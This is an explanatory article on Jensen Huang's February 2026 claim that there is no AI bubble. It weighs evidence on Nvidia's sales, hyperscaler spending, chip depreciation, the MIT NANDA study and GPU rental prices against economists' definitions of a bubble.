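# Jensen Huang's February 2026 claim that "there is no AI bubble"

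## Nvidia, AI spending and what counts as a bubble

On 14 February 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, told the South Korean newspaper Korea Economic Daily that there was no AI bubble. He said the world was at the start of an infrastructure project worth tens of trillions of dollars. Bloomingbit published the interview in English as *Jensen Huang*.

A bubble is, roughly, a rise in prices or investment well beyond what future earnings can justify, usually followed by a sharp fall. Nvidia was central to the debate over an AI bubble because much of the money spent on AI went towards its hardware.

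### How money reaches Nvidia

Nvidia was founded in 1993 and made its name with the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that draws the images in video games. A GPU does many small calculations at once, and neural networks, the software behind modern AI, need large numbers of such calculations. Games are now a small part of Nvidia's business. According to its *Annual Review* (2026), data centres accounted for $194 billion of the company's $216 billion in revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended in late January 2026. Nvidia also no longer sells mainly individual chips. One typical product is a liquid-cooled system of 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors, which comes with the networking equipment and software to join many such systems into one giant computer.

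Nvidia's most important buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital expenditure (capex), the money they spend on long-lived assets, now goes to data centres and the chips in them, and part of it ends up with Nvidia. In its annual report, Nvidia said it expected the cloud businesses of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle to be among the first to install its next generation of systems, and it counted Meta as a partner for several years to come. Oreskovic (2026), writing in Fortune, put data-centre spending in 2026 at about $700 billion. Nvidia also sells to smaller cloud companies, to ordinary businesses and to national AI projects, which brought it more than $30 billion in fiscal 2026.

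Suppose a law firm pays an AI company $100 for a month's use of its model, either by subscription or per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies often charge. Makers of AI models such as OpenAI and Anthropic run them on equipment that cloud providers host, so perhaps $60 of the $100 goes to a hyperscaler as rent. The hyperscaler pays for electricity and staff out of that $60, and the rest has to cover the cost of the machines. These figures are invented, but hyperscalers do buy the machines before users' money arrives, perhaps years before, and Nvidia counts the sale at the time. It becomes clear only later whether users' payments will cover the price of the machines.

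Until then, hyperscalers fund the spending with loans and profits from their older businesses, and AI companies fund it with money from their investors. Nvidia is one of those investors. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Nvidia News Stories Of 2025* (2025) lists its commitment of $100 billion to OpenAI. Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Some GPUs need no outside AI customer because hyperscalers use them in their own search, advertising and recommendation systems. The return on these GPUs comes as extra sales of something else, so outsiders can hardly measure it.

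### Price against fundamental value

Economists use "bubble" in more than one sense. Charles Kindleberger, a historian of financial crises, meant a rapid, unsustainable rise in an asset's price that ends in a collapse. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives the definition theorists prefer, in which a bubble exists when an asset's price departs from its fundamental value. That value is what all the cash the asset will pay out is worth today, and in practice the worry is a price above it. By this definition, a share can stay overpriced for years without crashing. Unforeseeable bad news can also cause a crash in a share that was never overpriced.

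A dollar due next year is worth less today than a dollar in hand, because the dollar in hand can earn a return in the meantime. Suppose a hypothetical share will pay $5 next year, with payments growing by 3% a year forever after that. If buyers require an 8% return, the share's fundamental value is the first payment divided by the difference between the two rates: 5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or $100. If the share sells for $140, the bubble is $40.

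If the growth forecast is changed to 5% a year, the same share is worth about $167, and at 1% it is worth about $71. Whether the $140 price is a bargain or a bubble therefore depends on what one believes about payments decades away, which no measurement today can settle. *Why Bubbles Occur* acknowledges that working out fundamental value in practice is often difficult and may be impossible.

Investors may knowingly pay more for an asset than it is worth because they expect to sell it for even more, according to Brunnermeier (2008) in *Bubbles*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory. If an investor pays $140 for an asset worth $100, the extra $40 earns no dividends, so it must grow by 8% a year to provide a required return of 8%. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the extra $40 vanishes, it must grow by 20% in every year that it survives (1.08 ÷ 0.9 = 1.2). Well-informed investors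 may still hold overpriced assets for a while. Brunnermeier reports that hedge funds tilted their portfolios heavily towards expensive technology shares between 1998 and 2000, when textbook theory implied that they should bet against the boom.

Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, emphasised psychology instead. In *Speculative Asset Prices* (2013), he described a bubble as a kind of social epidemic in which news of rising prices excites investors, and their excitement spreads along with stories that might justify the prices. He did not think a bubble had to burst suddenly, and he noted that the booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 all reflated within a few years. He also complained that the word had no widely accepted definition, and it still has none. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025) collects statements that "most economists" agree on one meaning and contrasts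 them with the many meanings in use.

Eugene Fama, another of that year's laureates, doubted that anyone could identify a bubble in time. He argued that if a bubble is an irrational rise that implies a predictable fall, somebody should be able to predict the fall, and statistical attempts to do so had failed. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tested this. It identified every case since 1928 in which the shares of a US industry had at least doubled in two years, both outright and relative to the market. There were 40. In 21 of them, prices then crashed, falling by at least 40% within two years. The other 19 did not crash, and the average later return across all 40 was close to the market's, so this part of the evidence supported Fama.

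The odds of a crash, however, rose steeply with the size of the run-up. They were about 20% for an industry that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points over two years, 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150. Even in the cases that ended in a crash, prices rose another 30% on average and peaked six months after the run-up first qualified, so an investor who had correctly called the bubble would have seemed wrong for half a year. Rising volatility and heavy issues of new shares helped to distinguish the run-ups that crashed from the rest, but sales growth did not in the US data. Nvidia's fast-growing sales therefore do not by themselves rule out a crash. The sample is small, though, and its cases overlap, since four of the 40 were part of the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

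### Overpriced shares and overbuilt capacity

A bubble can be in share prices, but people also speak of a bubble when companies build more than anyone will pay to use. Each kind can make the other larger. *Why Bubbles Occur* points out that prices above fundamental value can encourage the production of assets that cost more to make than they are worth. A company with highly priced shares can raise money cheaply and use it to build.

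A fall in Nvidia's shares and overbuilding of data centres can also happen separately. If every data centre pays for itself but competition forces Nvidia to cut its prices, its shares could halve with no capacity wasted. Hyperscalers could instead have built twice what users need. Nvidia would keep the money from the chips it has already delivered, and its customers would bear the loss. Nvidia would suffer later, when those customers ordered fewer chips.

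Railways are the usual example of a useful technology whose investors lost money. Saurel, in a personal newsletter, recalls that the nineteenth-century railway boom consumed immense capital and brought years of expense and bankruptcy before the tracks set off an industrial revolution. He offers this as a reason for patience with AI, but it is less reassuring for lenders. If a line cost $100 million to build, all borrowed at 6%, and earned $4 million a year, its builders would owe $6 million a year in interest and go bankrupt. A new owner could buy the line from the creditors for $40 million, earn 10% on that sum and keep the trains running, but the first investors would have lost most of their money. More recently, people kept using the internet after internet shares crashed in 2000. Brunnermeier notes that an index of those shares fell by more than 75% between March and the end of that year.

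The railway comparison is too favorable to AI in one respect. Track laid in a boom can serve later owners for decades, while a chip may be out of date within a few years, so there would be less of use for later owners to buy cheaply.

### Four claims in one sentence

"There is no AI bubble" could mean any of the following:

1. AI is useful.
2. Demand for AI chips is real now.
3. The spending will earn its cost back.
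4. Share prices are fair.

A speaker can prove one of these and seem to have proved another, so it is worth asking what evidence each would need.

AI's usefulness can be judged by comparing the same work done with and without it, or by the share of businesses that keep paying after a trial. In its 2026 letter to shareholders, Nvidia conceded that investors had questioned the returns on AI "for good reason", since early chatbots had done little productive work. It argued that AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out whole tasks, had changed this within six months. Even if they had, there could still be a bubble, as there was with railways, which were also useful.

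Orders, deliveries and rental prices are evidence of current demand. The spot rental price, which is the hourly price of renting a GPU without a long contract, is especially informative. If it holds steady while Nvidia ships more chips, the chips are probably being used, whereas a falling price may mean that some are idle. But strong demand shows only that buyers have money and expect to profit. In a railway bubble, a maker of rails would have had full order books until the first railway companies went bankrupt. Orders are also weaker evidence of what users will eventually pay when the supplier has financed the customer.

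Whether the spending earns its cost back depends on how much users pay, how much the machines cost to run and how long they stay worth running. Companies account for that lifespan through depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over the years they expect it to be useful. Suppose a cloud company buys servers for $100 million, collects $40 million a year by renting them out and spends $10 million a year on electricity and staff. If it expects the servers to last five years, it deducts $20 million of their cost from each year's income and reports a yearly profit of $10 million. If it expects them to last three years, it deducts $33 million and reports a yearly loss of about $3 million, even though its cash flows are the same.

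The lifetime used in the accounts is a forecast, and whether the servers repay their price depends on how long they actually stay useful. Servers that earn $30 million a year bring in $150 million over five years. If they become worthless after three, they bring in only $90 million, which is less than they cost. Four years would bring in $120 million, but an investor who requires a 10% return would value those four payments at only about $95 million today, still less than the price of the servers.

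Nvidia says in its letter to shareholders that CUDA, its programming software, lengthens the useful life of every system and keeps older generations valuable. But in the same annual report, it advertises that the coming Rubin chips will cut the cost per token by up to ten times compared with Blackwell, the previous generation. A customer with many Blackwell machines would then have to compete with rivals whose costs are far lower. Old chips may still be profitable while computing power is scarce, so the test of their lasting value is how much they rent for when it is plentiful.

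Fair share prices are the hardest of the four to establish, for the reasons that Fama and the invented $140 share suggest. Investors commonly start with the price-to-earnings ratio, a company's market value divided by its yearly profit. A company worth $1 billion that made $20 million last year has a trailing ratio of 50. If analysts forecast a profit of $40 million next year, its forward ratio is 25, and the shares look half as expensive. But the forward ratio depends on the forecast. If a building boom ends and profit falls to $10 million, buyers at $1 billion will have paid 100 times earnings. A modest ratio is therefore weak evidence of a fair price when the profits themselves come from the spending in dispute. Profits that last after customers have stopped expanding would be better evidence, but it takes years to see whether they do.

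### Huang's stake in the answer

Huang had a financial interest in the question. Nvidia's filings attribute 870.6 million shares to him as of 23 March 2026, or 3.58% of the company, which made him its largest individual shareholder, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant*. About 59 million of those shares belong to a family foundation and bring him no personal gain. Each one-dollar move in the share price changes the value of the rest, held by him and the family trusts, by about $812 million. Nvidia forbids its executives to hedge their shares, so he could not easily protect himself against a fall. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang forfeits US$108 million in unvested Nvidia equity* (2026) reports that when he briefly resigned in November 2026, a 4.3% drop in the shares cut his fortune by more than $6 billion.

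His pay supports the same conclusion. In fiscal 2026, 96% of his target pay depended on the company's performance. One set of share awards depended on Nvidia's yearly operating income, which rises with current demand for chips. Another depended on how its shares performed over three years compared with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Neither set depended directly on whether Nvidia's customers earned their money back.

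None of this makes Huang wrong. Of the four claims, his word carries most weight on the one about current demand, because a chip supplier sees orders long before the public does. He had to wait for his customers' financial results, like everyone else, to know the returns on a data centre.

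## October to December 2025: bubble warnings and Huang's first denials

Huang had been answering talk of an AI bubble since at least October 2025. That autumn, central bankers and well-known executives warned that investors might be paying too much for AI companies, and the investor Michael Burry accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits. Huang and Nvidia gave most of the reasoning behind his February remark in their replies.

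### The 95% study

The argument had grown louder in August, after *The GenAI Divide*, a study of companies trying out AI, came out of NANDA, a project on AI agents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Estrada (2025) reported in Fortune that about 5% of pilot programmes brought rapid revenue growth, while most had little or no measurable effect on profit. Many outlets shortened this to a failure rate of 95%. Technology shares fell sharply that week, and Kahn (2025) blamed the study. But Fortune (2025) also linked a sell-off that month to a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had used the word "bubble" in reply to a reporter, so the study's effect on the market is unclear.

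The headlines misrepresented the figure. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, found that 60% of the organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into successful use. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot, and about a quarter of those that did run one succeeded. To count as a success, a tool needed to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so a pilot that broke even was a failure, as was one on course to pay off in its second year. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that the figure leaves out general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. According to Wiblin, staff at more than 90% of the companies used such tools regularly.

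The sample was small. Estrada reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but Wiblin found only 52 interviews and 153 survey responses in the paper. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticized the main chart for giving no sample sizes. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin suspects, it represents two or three companies. With three successes in 52, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. The higher success rate of a quarter is no more reliable, since it is based on only about ten pilots (20% of 52).

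Wiblin adds that everyone who wrote the paper was developing or selling the kind of agent software it recommended. He concludes that the study was too weak to teach anyone anything new about AI, which seems right. Even a sound study would have measured only one source of the money eventually needed to pay for data centres.

### Officials and executives

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to Britain's financial system, met on 2 October and published its conclusions on 8 October. According to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), share prices looked "stretched" on several measures, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. The five largest companies in the S&P 500 made up nearly 30% of its value, a larger share than at any time in the previous 50 years.

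One of the committee's measures was the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over ten years so that one good year doesn't distort the result. By this measure, American shares were about as expensive as at the peak of the dot-com boom. The forward price-to-earnings ratio was less alarming. The S&P 500 stood at 25 times the next year's forecast profits, which was high by historical standards but below the dot-com peak.

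The committee listed several things that could stop the forecasts from coming true, including slow adoption, stronger competition and electricity shortages. It also mentioned breakthroughs that would change how much infrastructure AI needs, which could hurt companies that expect to earn revenue from building it. Nvidia, which the committee did not name, fits that description, so a discovery that made AI much cheaper to run could be good for AI and bad for Nvidia's shares. The committee said the risk of a sharp fall had increased but did not predict one.

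Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), also said in a speech on 8 October that valuations were heading towards the levels of the internet boom 25 years earlier. She warned that a sharp correction could drag down world growth.

Two executives had spoken less guardedly at a technology conference in Turin on 3 October. David Solomon, chief executive of the bank Goldman Sachs, said he would not be surprised if share prices fell within the next 12 to 24 months, and he expected much of the money going into AI to earn no return. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, spoke of an "industrial bubble" but insisted that the investment in AI infrastructure would prove worthwhile, according to Fortune. The railways show that a bubble can produce worthwhile infrastructure, so the evidence of AI's usefulness that Huang readily offered would not have settled for Bezos whether there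 was a bubble.

### Pet shops and Cisco

Huang compared the AI boom with the dot-com era in a CNBC interview on 8 October, calling the two periods "dramatically different" (Jain, 2025, *Jensen Huang Reportedly Downplays AI Bubble Concerns*). He said that in 2000 there were companies like Pets.com, and all the internet companies together were $30–40 billion "in size". The hyperscalers, by contrast, were already a $2.5 trillion business with about $500 billion of capex, he said, and were just starting to move from ordinary processors to GPUs.

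He did not say whether "size" meant sales or market value. Sales seem more likely, since Yahoo alone was worth more than $100 billion at its peak.

The comparison works well on one point. Pets.com had no other business to support it when its investors lost patience. A hyperscaler that wastes a year's capex still has its cloud, advertising or software customers, and by Huang's figures the capex was only a fifth of the business. Mass bankruptcy among Nvidia's largest customers was therefore unlikely, even if they had badly overbuilt.

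But large, profitable companies can be overpriced too. Burry, who became famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, made this point in the first post of his new newsletter. Fortune (2025) reports that he described the dot-com boom as one of "highly profitable large-caps", such as Microsoft, Intel, Dell and Cisco. Cisco sold the equipment that carried internet traffic, and Burry called Nvidia the Cisco of this boom. Quartz notes that Cisco lost almost 90% of its value when the earlier boom ended. The company survived, but its shares did not regain their 2000 peak until December 2025.

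Huang had compared the start-ups of 2000 with the giants of 2025. A like-for-like comparison would set Microsoft in 2000 beside Microsoft in 2025, and Pets.com beside the young AI companies that were spending more than they earned. His figures are good evidence that the biggest buyers could afford their purchases. They are of little use in judging whether Nvidia's shares were fairly priced, since some of Cisco's customers had been solvent too.

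### How long a chip earns its keep

Burry's more technical charge was that hyperscalers were understating depreciation. In a 10 November post on X, quoted in The Wealth Advisor's *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Accuses AI Hyperscalers Of Artificially Boosting Earnings*, he objected that they were buying Nvidia equipment "on a 2-3 yr product cycle" while assuming longer and longer lives for it in their accounts. He called this one of the more common frauds of modern times. *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his estimate that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, inflating profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. Burry, like Huang, had a financial stake in the question, since he was betting on a fall.

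Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips, which bring in $4 billion a year after electricity and other running costs. It can write them off over three years or six.

| | Over three years | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly depreciation, years 1–3 | $3.33 billion | $1.67 billion |
| Yearly reported profit, years 1–3 | $0.67 billion | $2.33 billion |
| Yearly reported profit, years 4–6, if the chips keep earning | $4 billion | $2.33 billion |
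| Loss after year 3, if the chips become worthless | None | $5 billion |

If the chips earn steadily for six years, the company reports $14 billion of total profit on either schedule, and the longer one describes the business better. If the chips become worthless after three years, the true profit is $2 billion. A company on the six-year schedule would by then have reported $7 billion and would have to write off $5 billion at once.

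The effect is larger when a company keeps buying. If it spends $10 billion every year, its depreciation in the third year is $10 billion on the short schedule and $5 billion on the long one. By the sixth year, it is $10 billion on both. Long schedules therefore raise reported profits most while spending is new or growing, as it was for the hyperscalers in 2025.

"Fraud" is too strong a word for this. The choice of depreciation schedule moves no cash, and Roytburg notes that Meta disclosed in its filings that it was extending the assumed lives of certain servers from four to five years to 5.5 years, starting in January 2025. Investors who disagree can redo the calculation. According to Roytburg, The Economist did so and found that three-year lives would cut the combined yearly pre-tax profits of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle by $26 billion, or about 8%. Two-year lives would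 double that cut. Burry's $176 billion averages nearly $59 billion a year, but it covers later years, when the companies would own many more chips. An 8% overstatement would not make a bubble on its own, and how long the chips actually last matters more than the lifespan used in the accounts.

Nvidia replied first on its November earnings call, where its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100 chips shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity, thanks to better software. The company then sent Wall Street analysts a memo, seven pages long according to Fortune (2025). Reuters' *Nvidia rebuts critics in memo to analysts amid pushback campaign* (2025) describes it as a point-by-point rebuttal of Burry and other writers. Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate* quotes a passage in which Nvidia said that customers depreciated GPUs over four to six years because that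 matched their experience, and that A100s still earned good margins. Zitron's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* quotes another, in which Nvidia said that some customers had lengthened their schedules because GPUs stayed profitable longer than expected, often for six years or more.

Some outside evidence supported Nvidia. Sherwood News cites a report that chips of the A100's generation were helping Oracle's margins while newer ones strained them. Fortune (2025) reports that the research firm Alpine Macro argued in December that fears about depreciation were exaggerated, partly because new software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as it originally was.

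Yet the A100 is limited evidence. Nvidia's own memo says the chip was released in 2020, so none had been in use for six years by November 2025. The A100 generation was also small, and it is much easier to find work for a few old chips than for many. Nvidia's data-centre sales were under $7 billion in the A100's first fiscal year, compared with $194 billion in fiscal 2026. Full use also does not show how much a chip earns, since its owner may have cut the rental price to keep it busy. Richard Jarc, an analyst whom Roytburg cites, argued that older chips stayed in demand largely because a few companies were using investors' money to sell computing below cost. He put a GPU's true economic life at one or two years.

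Huang himself had given critics a remark to quote in March 2025, when he joked that once Blackwell was shipping in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away". The DSHR's Blog post *Depreciation* (2025) quotes the joke and also describes how bitcoin miners wrote their machines off over five years, although more efficient ones made them uneconomic in about 16 months. The joke was wrong, at least for 2025. Nvidia sold about $2 billion of Hopper products in the quarter to October, well after Blackwell had become its main product, and Kress said the Hoppers already installed were fully used.

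Burry stood by his analysis, according to Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025). Based on the evidence available that autumn, five years was a defensible guess for the useful life of chips that companies had bought in 2020, while two years looked too pessimistic. Nobody could yet know how long the chips from the far larger purchases of 2024 and 2025 would stay useful. Those chips would age alongside millions of others, and Nvidia now planned to replace them with a better generation every year.

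### Three shifts on one earnings call

Huang set out his fullest answer of the year on 19 November, when Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $57 billion, 62% more than a year earlier. Its market value had dropped 10% in three weeks, according to Gerut (2025), in *Jensen Huang pours cold water on an AI bubble*. Huang raised the subject himself. As the transcript of Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) records, he mentioned the talk of a bubble and said, "From our vantage point, we see something very different." He then described three changes in computing that were happening at once:

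1. **From ordinary processors to GPUs.** For decades chipmakers cut the cost of computing by fitting ever more transistors on a chip, a trend known as Moore's law. The trend has slowed, so companies were moving older, non-AI work such as data processing and engineering simulation to GPUs. Huang said this kind of software accounted for hundreds of billions of dollars of cloud spending a year.
2. **From older machine learning to generative AI.** Hyperscalers were replacing the systems that rank search results, recommend videos and choose advertisements. Huang's example was Meta, which had reported that a new AI model raised ad conversions, the cases in which an advertisement leads to a purchase or similar action, by more than 5% on Instagram and 3% on the Facebook feed.
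3. **To AI agents and machines.** Coding assistants, legal assistants and self-driving cars were creating products and companies that had not existed before.

Huang used these shifts to argue against a bubble when he answered a question from Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America. Nvidia expected the world to spend $3–4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by 2030, and Arya asked how much of that customers would pay from their own cash flow and how much would depend on finance from suppliers. Huang said that his customers' financing was up to them, then that the first two shifts required hundreds of billions of dollars of capex, which was "fully cash flow funded". He said that agents accounted for the spending above that and would bring in new revenue, and that other countries and industries would also raise their own money.

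Huang's underlying complaint was that sceptics compared all of the hyperscalers' capex with the modest revenue of chatbots. In his view, much of the equipment was doing work that existing businesses already paid for. This is a fair correction to anyone who divides total capex by OpenAI's sales.

But a company with large profits can buy $10 billion of chips out of cash flow and still lose most of the money. Its shareholders would bear that loss rather than lenders, which makes a financial crisis less likely. Huang also gave no figures for how much of the capex belonged to each shift.

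Replacing ordinary processors is the safest of the three purchases. If a bank pays $100 million a year for computing and GPUs can do the same work for $60 million, it should switch regardless of how well chatbots do. Its total spending should then fall by $40 million unless it finds more work for the machines. This shift can therefore explain why money moved from other chipmakers to Nvidia, but it can't easily explain why total spending rose so much. Kress said on the same call that analysts' forecasts for the largest cloud companies' 2026 capex had risen by more than $200 billion since January, to roughly $600 billion.

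The second shift can explain some of that growth, because better advertising brings in more money. If a new model raises sales by 4% at a company that sells $150 billion of advertising a year, the company gains $6 billion a year. Over five years, that would pay for $30 billion of equipment, before electricity and other costs. To justify another $30 billion the next year, though, the company would need another 4% gain, and part of any gain may come from advertisers who move their budgets from a rival platform. Meta's percentages measure conversions, which may not raise revenue by the same amount, and Huang did not say what the new model had cost.

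Kress said the first two shifts would supply roughly half of Nvidia's long-term opportunity. If she meant half of the $3–4 trillion a year, work that hyperscalers already did would justify $1.5–2 trillion of yearly spending by the end of the decade. That is at least two and a half times what the largest cloud companies together were expected to spend in 2026, so even the supposedly safe half of the forecast relied on very fast growth.

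The other half had to come largely from agents, where Nvidia could cite fast growth but not yet large revenue. Kress pointed to Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $7 billion in October. Two more sevenfold increases would take it to $343 billion, but two doublings would take it to only $28 billion. Only the larger figure could support an enormous number of data centres, and in November 2025 nobody could say which would prove more accurate. Nvidia was also planning to invest in Anthropic, as it was in OpenAI, so the doubts about circular financing applied to both.

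Huang also argued, as a selling point, that the same GPUs can serve all three shifts, so a customer that buys them for agents can use them for advertising or data processing if agents disappoint. This protects a single buyer much more than it would protect the industry. If every hyperscaler moved its spare chips to the same older work at once, there would be far more computing power than that work needed, and the price of computing power would fall.

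Huang's "vantage point" was that of a supplier with more orders than it could fill. Kress said cloud providers were sold out and that Nvidia foresaw $500 billion of revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin systems across 2025 and 2026. By the following May, Burry (2026) accepted in *The Heretic's Guide to AI's Stars Part III* that Nvidia was "benefitting from strong demand", but he disagreed with Huang's reading of it, attributing the demand to a few large buyers in a phase of training and benchmarking that he did not expect to last.

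## January to early February 2026: Huang's fuller case for the spending

In November, Huang had asked investors to trust what Nvidia could see in its order book. In the weeks before his interview with the Korea Economic Daily, he proposed evidence that outsiders could check, the price of renting a GPU. He also explained at more length why the spending had to be so large. He did this mainly in two conversations, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January and on CNBC on 6 February.

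### The five-layer cake

At Davos, Huang spoke with Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock and interim co-chair of the World Economic Forum. Fink had good reason to bring up a bubble. *Jensen Huang says AI bubble fears are dwarfed* (Lichtenberg and Nolan, 2026) reports that a day earlier Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, which is one of Nvidia's largest customers, had joined those warning of possible trouble.

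In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Huang describes AI as a "five-layer cake". Energy is the bottom layer, followed by chips and computing equipment (Nvidia's layer), cloud services, AI models and, at the top, applications in fields such as finance, health care and manufacturing.

Huang began explaining the size of the spending by contrasting AI with older software. Older software is "pre-recorded", he said, because programmers write out its steps in advance. An AI model works out each answer when a user asks for it, so every use takes chips and electricity. Older programs also need computing power to run, but usually far less. The applications can't earn anything until the layers beneath them exist, and more users mean more data centres. Huang said that people saw a bubble because the investments were large, and that they were large because every layer needed infrastructure. He put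 the spending so far at "a few hundred billion dollars" and said the project needed trillions.

The cake explains why the spending has to come before the income. Whether enough income will follow depends on the top layer, where Huang said "economic benefit will happen". As evidence about that layer, he said that venture capitalists had invested more than $100 billion in 2025, mostly in young companies building AI applications. But that figure measures investment in the layer, not the income from it that has to pay for the chips. Venture investment was also at a record shortly before internet shares crashed in 2000.

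Huang also pointed to factories planned or under construction in the lower layers. The chipmaker TSMC was planning 20 plants, the computer makers Foxconn, Wistron and Quanta were building 30 more, and the memory maker Micron had begun investing $200 billion in the United States. These companies were all responding to the same expected demand, so their plans do not independently confirm it. If applications disappoint, both the factories and the data centres will be surplus.

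The claim that the build-out had barely begun is also not evidence against a bubble. Spending $500 billion completes 5% of a $10 trillion project only if somebody pays for the other 95%. If demand runs out at $1 trillion, the build-out was already half finished. The figure of "a few hundred billion" was also low, since in October Huang had put the hyperscalers' capex at about $500 billion for a single year.

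On the same day, he gave another interviewer a far larger total. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO says AI boom is fueling the 'largest' infrastructure buildout*, he cited "a lot of estimates" of $85 trillion over 15 years, or nearly $5.7 trillion a year. He justified it by the size of what AI might improve, saying that research and operating expenses made up twenty-odd trillion dollars of the world's $100 trillion of industry. On those figures, AI infrastructure would cost around a quarter as much each year as the spending it was meant to make more productive. That could be worthwhile if the gains were enormous, but Huang did not say how large he expected them to be.

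Huang also denied a bubble more directly to Fox Business than at Davos. At Davos, Fink said "we're far from an AI bubble", summarizing what he had heard, and Huang answered by proposing his rental test. Huang told Fox Business that "we're nowhere near a bubble right now".

### Seven or eight more years

By the time Huang appeared on CNBC, four of his biggest customers had announced their 2026 budgets. CNBC put the total for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at up to $660 billion. Bloomberg's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure and said each company's budget would be close to or above its combined spending over the previous three years. Huang called this level of spending appropriate and sustainable and expected the build-out to continue for seven to eight years, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Capital Spending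 Is Appropriate, Sustainable* (2026).

Huang's reason was that his customers' cash flow would soon begin to rise, according to Osipov, a writer for the investment site Oninvest. In November, by contrast, he had stressed that existing cash flow could pay for much of the equipment.

A rough calculation shows how much income the spending would need to bring in. If two-thirds of the $660 billion went on equipment that lasts five years, that equipment would need to bring in $88 billion a year, after running costs, to recover its $440 billion price. If the companies kept buying at the same rate, after five years they would have five such purchases in service, which together would need to bring in $440 billion a year, after running costs, to break even. The two-thirds is an assumption, and some of the income would come from better advertising rather than from AI customers. But Huang expected spending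 to grow, which would raise the income needed.

*Nvidia CEO Huang*, a post on the blog of the engineering society IEEE ComSoc, quotes Huang as saying that AI companies would keep "doubling" their investment "to the extent that people continue to pay for the AI" and the companies could make a profit from it. That condition makes his forecast hard to dispute, because companies that profit from an investment are likely to invest again. Sceptics doubted that the condition would hold.

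Huang had weaker grounds for thinking that it would. He said Anthropic and OpenAI were both "making great money", but he must have meant revenue, since both were spending more than they earned. He added that doubling their computing power would quadruple their revenue. That may have been a fair description of companies that were turning customers away, but it can't be a general rule. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. If each doubling of its computing power quadrupled that figure, four doublings would take it to $2.3 trillion.

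The seven- or eight-year build-out is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it would end in 2033 or 2034, and a hyperscaler that bought chips in the final year would need customers for them for several years afterward. Nvidia's sales would presumably fall after the build-out, and much of the value of its shares depends on profits after 2034.

### The share price on 6 February

Nvidia's shares closed 7.8% higher on the day of the CNBC interview. It was their biggest rise since April 2025 and added about $325 billion to the company's value, according to the MarketWatch and Bloomberg figures that Osipov cites. Some outlets linked the rise to the interview, including Asianet Newsable in its headline *NVDA Shares Rally As Huang Says Demand For AI Is ‘Sky High’* (2026).

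Huang's remarks may have helped, but other causes were probably more important. Amazon had said late the previous day that it expected to spend about $200 billion in 2026, more than Wall Street had forecast, and Alphabet had announced a similar plan a day before that. Choe (2026), in *Dow soars by 1,200 points to top 50,000 for the first time*, attributed chipmakers' gains to hopes that such spending would continue. The whole market was also recovering from a bad week. The S&P 500 had its best day since May. Nvidia had been down just over 10% for the week and finished it about 3% lower. Broadcom, which helps Google make chips that compete with Nvidia's, rose 7.1%, and the cloud company CoreWeave rose about 20%.

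The timing fits this account only loosely. *Stock Market Update* (2026) showed the S&P 500 up 1.7% at 1:05 pm in New York, a few minutes before Bloomberg published its report of Huang's remarks, though the interview may already have been on air. The index closed up 2%.

Shares of Amazon, one of the companies that would spend the money, fell 5.6% on the same day. The rise in the shares of Nvidia, which would receive the money, therefore suggests only that investors expected the spending to happen, not that they agreed with Huang that it would pay off.

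### Rental prices from 2023 to 2026

Huang told Fink that "one good test on the AI bubble" was how hard it had become to rent an Nvidia GPU. He said that spot rental prices were rising for both the latest chips and "two-generation-old GPUs". Blackwell was the latest generation in wide use, so two generations back meant the A100. On CNBC he said that customers were renting every GPU Nvidia had ever sold, including the A100.

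No single exchange records what people pay for GPUs, so several firms compile their own figures. One of the longest public series comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the composite price combines survey data with offers from large clouds, smaller providers and online marketplaces. SemiAnalysis also gives the price range for the middle half of one-year contracts. The table shows hourly prices for one H100.

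| Period | Composite price | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| December 2025 | $2.81 | $1.45–2.00 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
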